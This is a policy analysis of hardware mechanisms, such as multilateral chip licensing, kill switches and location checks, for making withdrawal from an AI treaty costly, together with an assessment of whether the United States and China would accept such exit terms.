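A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or server that reports on, limits or stops its use. It could penalise a state for leaving even if all its data centres are at home. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves out two such mechanisms, mutual kill switches and multilateral licensing. Under multilateral licensing, a state's chips stop working once the other members stop signing approvals, so those members need not agree on a penalty when the state leaves.

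### How a licence keeps a chip running

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed design for sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a small "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. If several states shared control, licensing could work like this.

1. During assembly, the manufacturer loads a public key from each state into the guarantee processor. A public key can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one. Each state keeps the private key that produces its signatures.
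2. Before a licence runs out, the chip's operator asks the states for a new one. Each state that agrees signs a short file that names the chip and gives an expiry date. The operator can load the file from a physical drive, so the chip needs no internet connection.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against its stored keys. If enough of them are genuine, the chip runs until the new expiry date.
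4. If the licence expires and no valid replacement has arrived, the guarantee processor stops the chip or slows it down.

A licence can also limit computation instead of time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which a regulator or treaty body gives each chip a budget of arithmetic operations, and the user must apply for more when the budget runs out.

Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so it could block a command to stop, but it could not forge another state's signature on a new licence.

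*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also considers a system in which the rules themselves expire. All the approving states would sign each update to the chips' software, and a chip that had not received a new update within, say, three months would lock down. This would be a poor way to penalise withdrawal, because one state could stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of states extend the existing rules, so that no single state could do this. Licences for individual chips avoid the problem, since the other states can refuse to renew the departing state's licences and keep renewing their own.

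### How many signatures

Petrie and colleagues leave open whether a chip should need a licence from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. The choice determines how much a state loses by leaving. Suppose five states hold keys and one of them withdraws. It will always sign for its own chips, so whether they keep working depends on how many of the other four must also sign, and whether they do.

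| Signatures a chip needs | Refusals needed to stop the departing state's chips |
|---|---|
| One of five | The others cannot stop them |
| Two of five | All four |
| Three of five | Three |
| Four of five | Two |
| All five | One |

If chips need all five signatures to run, the departing state must persuade every other key holder to sign, whereas under an embargo it may need only one important supplier to defy the ban. If chips need only three signatures, two friendly governments are enough to keep them running, and the state can bargain with those governments as it would under ordinary sanctions.

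The strictest rule also lets any one government shut down another's chips for reasons unrelated to the treaty. If only the United States and China held keys, the only options would be a one-signature rule, which would restrain neither of them, and a two-signature rule, which would let each shut down the other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a milder version, in which the other side can see licences but cannot veto them. A departing state would then lose some secrecy but no computing power.

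### Kill switches, location checks and cameras

| Control | How it works | What a departing state loses |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral licence | Each chip needs regular signed approvals | Its licensed chips, as their approvals run out |
| Mutual kill switch | Each side can permanently disable the other's chip clusters | Whole clusters at once, if the other side acts |
| Location check | A chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly where it is | The use of chips that it moves to an unapproved place |
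| Permanent monitoring | Cameras, sensors and guarded gates track the chips and their use | Secrecy, until it removes the equipment |

A kill switch does more damage than an expired licence, but a government has to decide to use it. That government would be destroying property worth billions of dollars and might expect retaliation in kind. The departing state would also have no reason to change its mind, because the chips could not be restored. An expired licence does no permanent harm, because a new signature restarts the chip.

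Location checks usually show only which country a chip is in, so they would do little to a state that kept its chips at home. They matter more for data centres abroad, since a chip that works only near an approved server would be useless once its owner shipped it home. The server's operator could also refuse to answer a particular chip, which would turn the check into an off-switch. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity from the server and letting chips rely on servers in several countries.

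Monitoring imposes the smallest loss on a departing state, but it relies mostly on equipment that already exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that inspectors could begin continuous monitoring of data centre gates in under two years, following a practice from the START nuclear treaty. Sensors on the chips would take one to three years. After leaving, a state could remove all this equipment, and the only consequence would be the alarm this caused. A treaty could add another consequence by making working cameras a condition of each licence renewal.

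### A million chips on 90-day licences

Suppose a state has a million licensed chips, each as powerful as an Nvidia H100. Every licence lasts 90 days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly, so about 11,000 licences expire each day. If the state announces its withdrawal and the other states stop signing renewals that day, two-thirds of its chips are still running after 30 days, one-third after 60 and none after 90.

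The table shows what happens if some of the million chips lack the controls, perhaps because the state bought them before the treaty. The last column shows how long the chips still running after day 90 would need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. All million chips together would need about two weeks.

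| Chips without controls | Running on day 30 | Running on day 60 | Running on day 90 | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667,000 | 333,000 | 0 | Impossible |
| 10,000 | 670,000 | 340,000 | 10,000 | About four years |
| 200,000 | 733,000 | 467,000 | 200,000 | 72 days |
| 500,000 | 833,000 | 667,000 | 500,000 | 29 days |

A state with only a small stock of uncontrolled chips falls far behind its rivals, but a fifth of the chips is enough for a large training run in under three months. The controls therefore do little until most old chips have been replaced, altered or put under inspection. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing chips, then recalling some to add the controls. Even 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so inspectors would still need to find small stocks.

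Slowing the chips instead of stopping them has a similar effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. A million unlicensed chips would do the work of 10,000 licensed ones, as in the table's second row.

If the state could renew licences early, it would renew every one the day before announcing its withdrawal and keep all one million chips working for another 90 days. The treaty could prevent this by allowing renewal only in the last few days of a licence.

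Stopping renewals on the day of the announcement would also penalise a state that was still obeying the treaty and might change its mind. With 12 months' notice, the other members could keep signing licences for about nine months, as long as the state complied, and then stop so that the last licences expired around the exit date. If they signed until that date, the state would leave with an average of 45 days' running time on each chip. Together, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, enough for three of the training runs in the table.

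The licences would not affect chips that the state made after leaving. If it could produce 50,000 uncontrolled chips a month and added each one to the same training run as it arrived, it would finish the run in about four and a half months. Licensing would have lengthened its breakout time from two weeks to more than four months, which would give the others time to respond but would not disarm the state.

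### From proposals to working hardware

Much of the early work aimed to enforce American export controls. In January 2024, RAND described its scheme, which it called "offline licensing". The same month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne and others. In an export control scheme, the United States would be the only licensor, so no other country would have a say over the hardware. Multilateral licensing needs similar technology but has to satisfy governments that distrust each other.

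The quickest route is to change the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appeared to have. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years. They think such licences are very unlikely to be secure against a state, though cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help.

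Building the controls into new chips would be more secure but take longer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of separate security blocks inside each chip, each of which needs a valid licence. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, about half of one percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design could also check claims about how a model was trained. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers several ways to build it, including firmware changes, additions to existing machines, and chips with the controls already inside. Petrie and colleagues expect a very high standard of physical security to take several years. After that, the new chips would still have to replace the old ones.

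Parts of the system already exist as commercial products. Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, and Nvidia's recent chips can encrypt their work and prove to another computer which software they are running. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in. These products do not have to withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to bypass these features.

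American policy has focused on where chips are located. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such checks on exported chips. Neither measure would let a foreign government approve or refuse the use of American chips, so neither would penalize the United States for leaving a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the countries that make the latest chips could jointly require location checks, control by several parties and remote enforcement.

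### A state that makes its own chips

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with its own chip industry could leave gradually by making chips without the controls, but they argue that this would be slow enough for the other members to react. They also point out that no state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders, and suggest that a treaty could keep the chain divided. Under such a treaty, inspectors would watch each member's chip factories, so a state could not stockpile uncontrolled chips before giving notice.

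This reply is more convincing for the United States than for China, which is spending heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. If China's chip industry caught up, licensing would delay China for less time, while the delay for the United States would stay the same.

### Security against a determined government

The controls would have to resist a government with skilled engineers, plenty of money and physical possession of the chips. Today's chips are a poor starting point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that makers of high-performance chips mostly appear to neglect important security practices, such as testing by leading outside experts. If a security flaw turned up after the treaty took effect, members might have to replace millions of expensive chips.

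Aarne and Petrie would rely on several layers of protection. International staff would watch production and test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in every thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and over 99 percent from a batch of 5,000. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, so that neither had to trust the other's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security from, for example, 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

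The most dangerous failure would affect only one side. If a state secretly found a way around the controls, it could withdraw with working chips and refuse to sign for everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie examine what this does to a treaty with a simple model of two equal rivals. A state has no reason to leave as long as

V × (1 − p) × w < 1,

where V is the value of winning an AI race compared with staying in the treaty, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to leave goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, the treaty holds as long as w is below about 74 percent.

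If V is 3, w must be below 37 percent to deter a state from leaving. Inspections alone could hardly keep it that low, because even if the others reacted at once, two equal rivals would each have about an even chance of winning. Working licences might do so, since the departing state's chips would stop while the others' kept running. But if that state had secretly defeated the controls, w would rise towards 100 percent, and the state would have a reason to leave even at V = 1.5. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument about rules that chips enforce automatically, and conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. In their model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, and they accept that a more realistic model could make leaving somewhat more tempting.

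### Switching off a rival in a crisis

A government might withhold its signatures during a trade war or military confrontation, even if no state had left the treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the main objection to remote off-switches, because whoever controls them gains leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

Nvidia and the Chinese government have already argued over a simpler version of this problem. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip whose performance had been reduced to comply with export controls. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote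 that its chips did not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that Washington promoted in the 1990s and later abandoned.

China suspected that the United States might secretly control chips in Chinese data centres. Multilateral licensing would be open, and China would hold its own key, but that would not reassure Beijing if it suspected that the chip also contained a hidden control. Aarne and Petrie take such suspicion seriously, noting speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that both sides review an open design or develop a new one together, and either might ease China's concern. Reber's objection is harder to meet, because an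 attacker could still misuse an off-switch that all the governments know about.

Longer licences would protect a state from a sudden shutdown if a rival stopped signing them in a crisis. But if each chip held a year's approval in reserve, a state that withdrew could also keep using its chips for a year. With 90-day licences, a state has at most three months to settle a dispute before all its chips stop, and the first ones stop within a day.

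### Hospitals and other civilian users

Many AI chips serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses, which would suffer if a government left the treaty or if the licensing system broke down. A software fault, a lost key or a missed deadline could stop chips in a country that did not intend to withdraw. Scher and Thiergart warn that cutting power to a whole data centre could also interrupt important services unrelated to AI, and they recommend keeping AI chips and other computers at separate sites. Licensing is more selective because it would stop only the chips that carry the controls.

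Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline of computing that no government could switch off. Small clusters with slow outside connections could always run, and so could models the authorities had already approved as safe. A departing state would then be unable to do large training runs but would keep its approved medical software.

This would focus the cost of withdrawal on the activity the treaty restricts, but it would be hard to build. Nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might be permanent, and an approved model might turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the technology could include a baseline. So the first licensed chips would probably stop civilian work too, unless the treaty exempted the chips that essential services used. Exempt chips would need close inspection, because a departing state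 could use them for training.

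## Whether the United States and China would accept costly exit

Multilateral licensing, like every other way to raise the cost of withdrawal, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing before it could restrain either of them. Neither government is known to have taken a position on exit terms for an AI treaty. The best guide to how they would respond is what they have said about controlling AI and which agreements they have signed or left, up to early December 2026.

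### Washington's words and withdrawals

The Trump administration agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI with China, but it set a limit on them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and said that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

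These statements are directed at international bodies more than at limits agreed with China. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". An exit clause that put American chips under the control of an international body, as the MIRI draft does, is plainly what Kratsios rejects. Each country could instead have the sole right to penalize the other's withdrawal. That would avoid the international body but give Beijing power over American companies, which the administration is unlikely to prefer.

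The United States has spent the past two years leaving international bodies.

| Body or treaty | Decision | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency | July 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| 66 organisations in one order, including the UN climate convention | January 2026 | Varies; a year after notice for the climate convention |

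The WHO case comes closest to a test of exit costs. The organisation's constitution has no withdrawal clause, so when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave on condition that the country give a year's notice and pay its dues for the current financial year in full. The Trump administration waited out the year, which was a small burden. But nobody could enforce the payment condition, and the United States left with about $260 million unpaid, by the WHO's count.

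The United States also served the notice period when it left three arms control treaties: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, in 2020. Russia was the main partner in all three, so this is limited evidence, but it suggests that American governments of the past 25 years have been willing to use exit clauses.

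### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can block one when all 100 vote. Several bilateral nuclear treaties have passed easily. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988, START by 93 to 6 in 1992 and the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads by 95 to 0 in 2003. New START passed by a narrower margin in 2010, 71 to 26.

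The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 48 to 51 in 1999, even though President Clinton had tried to reassure senators that leaving would be possible. He had promised to be ready to withdraw under the treaty's supreme-interests clause if officials could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to deterrence. A president presenting an AI treaty with costly exit could not offer that reassurance.

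Other routes are easier, but they weaken the commitment. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary law, as it did for the 1972 interim agreement on offensive nuclear weapons. A president can also make some agreements without Congress, as President Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, but a successor can then drop them the same way. A 1961 statute bars the executive from limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a law. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count as such a limit.

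Congress has shown that it will make it hard to leave a treaty it values. Since December 2023, a statute has barred the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. The statute is untested, and a president might ignore it. In 2020, the first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty without the 120 days' warning that Congress had required by law, and Justice Department lawyers later called that requirement unconstitutional.

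### What Beijing proposes and what it refuses

China talks about international AI bodies far more warmly than the United States does. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 his government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. After the September summit, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

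China could support an organisation without accepting its orders. China's 2023 initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty, and in a UN process it could veto any Security Council penalty. China's record with outside enforcement varies by subject.

| Subject | What China has accepted | What China has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Binding World Trade Organization rulings; it ended quotas on rare earth exports in 2015 after losing a case | |
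| Chemical weapons | Routine international inspections | |
| Nuclear technology | IAEA inspections at civilian sites that it selects | Limits on its arsenal |
| Law of the sea | The 1982 convention, with some disputes excluded | The 2016 arbitration ruling for the Philippines, which it called null and void |
| Hong Kong | The 1984 declaration with Britain | Continued British claims under it; in 2017 an official said that the document no longer had practical significance |

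China has accepted binding rulings where the same rules applied to its competitors and the worst penalty was a proportionate loss of trade. It has refused them in territorial disputes and has accepted no limits on its nuclear forces. Frontier AI has both commercial and military uses, so either precedent could apply. If Chinese leaders came to see large data centres as they see missiles, China's record on trade would not help predict whether they would accept costly exit.

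China has not left arms control agreements as often as the United States has, partly because it has joined few treaties that limit its forces. But it has suspended contacts with the United States over other disputes. In 2022 it cut several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. An AI treaty would need a rule to keep inspections going during such disputes.

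### What the two governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which differ mainly in the name of the technology, which Trump calls "super intelligence", and in whether the next exchange would come "by" or "in" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments. Neither government's text defines an incident. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

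The channel also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

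US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more ambitious, saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear from public accounts whether the dialogue held its own session there.

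Bessent reported one result, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's version was looser, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

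Military contacts have continued. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and, in Shanghai later that month, unsafe encounters between their forces. But a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished in early December, days before the year's fourth Trump–Xi meeting, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

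None of these arrangements is known to have exit terms. The published passages on the dialogue and channel include no notice period, withdrawal clause or penalty, and the understanding on military decisions has no published text. Either government could end its participation by not answering a call. These arrangements are little evidence of how the two governments would react to costly exit, because neither has yet promised anything that would be burdensome to keep.

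A third document, the declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued on 19 November, bears on duties that outlast membership. In it they declared that "the principle of state consent" is of paramount importance and that the International Criminal Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction, according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that Washington had imposed new sanctions on the court the month before. Three permanent members of the Security Council were therefore objecting together to a court that claims authority over citizens of states outside its treaty. Drafters could present a penalty as consistent with the declaration if states consent to it by signing. A tribunal free to interpret a former member's duties would be much harder to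 defend.

### Would a high price keep both out?

One argument is that heavy penalties for withdrawal would either keep the two essential members, the United States and China, out of an AI treaty or leave the treaty without substance. The American record and China's record on nuclear limits both support the first concern. The second follows from Downs and colleagues' point about compliance, that states mostly sign agreements to do what they already intended. The two governments could easily accept a heavy penalty for leaving a treaty that only required them to keep humans involved in major military operations, since neither would give up much by joining or ever want to leave.

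Finke's ranking of what governments want supports the same conclusion. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but he still expects them to care more about preserving their sovereignty than about being able to verify when the limits should be relaxed. The only aim he ranks above sovereignty is relaxing the limits in line with the true level of risk. He also expects states to be less willing to join if an expert council could end the limits, since they might disagree with its judgement.

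The opposing view is that a government that fears its rival will leave has a reason to want exit to be costly for both. The United States reasoned this way about other countries in 2005, when it sought tougher penalties for states that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though as a nuclear power it had no wish to leave itself.

Belief in danger strengthens this argument, and the race model that Aarne and Petrie use can show by how much. Suppose staying in the treaty is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth 3, losing is still worth nothing, and the first state to leave has an even chance of winning.

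| Believed chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Value of leaving | Exit cost needed to make staying better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | More than 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.35 | More than 0.35 |
| 20% | 1.20 | More than 0.20 |
| One-third | 1.00 | About zero |

A government that puts the danger above one-third would stay in the agreement even without a penalty for leaving. For comparison, Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. If such a government believed its rival put the danger at 10 percent, it would want the rival to face an exit cost above 0.35, and it could accept the same cost itself because it would not expect to leave. It might also want the cost in place to restrain its own successors.

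The two views therefore describe different political conditions, and the first fits the present better. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", VOA reports, and his administration's answer to dangerous Chinese models is that American laboratories should stay ahead. But a government that thinks this way would not sign a strict limit on training even if it could leave freely. By the time Washington and Beijing were negotiating such a limit, they would probably be frightened enough for the second view to apply. Costly exit would still deter a government that was frightened but doubted that its fear would last, or that did not trust the inspections.

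Some opinion in Washington has already changed. VOA notes that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data for most other countries. People who support limits may still not accept a penalty for leaving an agreement that sets them.

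### The leader's problem and the follower's

The United States leads in AI, and its leaders treat that lead as the condition for slowing down. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and found that nobody had a clear answer, and that policy seemed to imply "the larger, the better" (Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). She attributes this more to anxiety about China than to measured capabilities, since evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

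If she is right, it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept a long treaty with costly exit, because a pause would look dangerous if the American lead were small and unnecessary if it were large. Each advance that Chinese developers made within the treaty's limits would also renew calls to leave. The leading country would want either an easy way out or firm limits on the algorithms that let the follower catch up.

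The follower has a different complaint, which is that costly exit from an unequal limit would lock it into the inequality as well as the treaty. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* explains that Beijing has little incentive to accept nuclear limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A treaty that froze that gap would make China's inferiority permanent. The 1922 naval treaty similarly held Japan to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan demanded equality in the 1930s and left the treaty when it did not get it.

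A follower could nevertheless want costly exit more than the leader does, if the leader has more chips and could race faster once free of the agreement. China would have this reason, as State B does in the earlier model of unequal states. But McGuire argues that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and a state that expects to overtake its rival has less reason to make its own exit costly.

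Each country would also favour the penalties that hurt the other more. Washington would like to cut a departing state off from foreign chips, because it has more influence over their supply than Beijing does. Beijing would distrust any control built into the chips, fearing a hidden remote shut-off. It might prefer a long notice period or a loss of trade privileges that would hurt both countries about equally. The September summit produced one modest privilege that could be withdrawn, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

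### Making the terms easier to accept

Drafters could let governments try the treaty before leaving becomes costly. Suppose a government thinks the inspections have a 60 percent chance of working. If they work, the treaty is worth 4 to it. If they fail, it loses 8, because it is stuck in the treaty while its rival cheats undetected. The treaty's expected value is then −0.8, so the government refuses. With a one-year trial and free exit, it loses only 1 if inspections fail, and the expected value rises to 2. But the rival can also leave freely during the trial. If its departure would reduce the treaty's value to the government by 5, the trial is worth having only if the chance of departure is below 40 percent.

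The timing of a trial matters as much as its length. In the earlier two-state example, a state that knows what it would gain by leaving does so 80 percent of the time when exit is free. If the trial ended after both states had learned their gains, at least one would leave before the end 96 percent of the time. A trial should therefore run long enough to test the inspections but end before either side thinks it can win the race. Nobody can know in advance when that will happen, which is a reason to keep the trial to about a year.

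Exit costs that rise in steps would soften the deadline. For example, the notice period could grow from three months to 12, while the duty to dismantle large clusters on exit could cover a tenth of them at first and all of them by the fourth year. Many treaties instead restrict exit most at the start, as the Paris Agreement did with its initial bar on withdrawal. Initial restrictions protect partners who invest early, while rising costs suit partners who do not yet trust the inspections. Tying each step to a completed round of inspections would give both sides a reason to accept it. Because a state could stall inspections to delay the next step, each step would also need a date by which it takes effect regardless.

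The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came with something like a trial period. In 1972 the American delegation stated that if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, this could jeopardise American supreme interests and give a basis for withdrawal. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years. A declared way out may reassure a government enough that it stays.

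Equal terms are politically easier to defend, and both governments already invoke reciprocity when describing their relations, but the same terms can affect the two countries differently. If the leader had a million chips in large clusters and the follower had 300,000, a duty to give up every large cluster on leaving would take more than three times as many chips from the leader. A duty to give up 30 percent would leave the leader with 700,000, more than twice the follower's original stock, so the leader could leave and race. A duty to give up everything protects the follower, and the leader would probably demand something in return, such as tighter limits on research.

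A government might accept costly exit if the exit costs were waived once its rival had cheated. The law of treaties already lets members suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but the parties usually dispute the facts, as Washington and Moscow did over missiles. A treaty could instead waive the costs when inspectors confirmed a breach. If inspectors falsely reported a breach by each of two members once in 50 years on average, the chance of wrongly waiving the costs at least once within five years would be about 18 percent. Requiring two independent teams to agree would cut that to about 0.4 percent, but more cheating would go unconfirmed. If each team caught 80 percent of real breaches, both would catch only 64 percent.

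Both governments would have to accept the body that gives the confirmation. Kratsios's objection to global governance makes a UN agency unlikely, and a panel with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese could deadlock. A panel of technical staff with a neutral chair might work for narrow factual questions, such as whether a sealed cluster had been opened.

A two-state core would avoid much of this difficulty. The United States and China would accept strict exit terms towards each other, while other members could leave on easier terms, since few of them could build a frontier model quickly. This resembles the bilateral nuclear treaties that the Senate has approved more readily than the test ban, and it would not need a large international body. It fits less well with China's wish to see the UN at the centre, and the other members would resent rules made for them by two governments. The United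 States and China would also each have to accept the strict terms for data centres their companies own in other countries, or either could move its chips to a member with easier terms.

Officials could test these terms in role-playing exercises before negotiating them. In one existing exercise about an AI race, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies. Organisers could offer some teams a treaty with free exit, others a full lock from the first day, and others a one-year trial followed by rising exit costs, then compare how many sign and how many later leave. Players do not risk losing an election or a war, so the results would not predict what Trump or Xi would do. They could still show whether a trial period persuades teams that would refuse a full lock to sign, and whether those teams stay once the trial ends.
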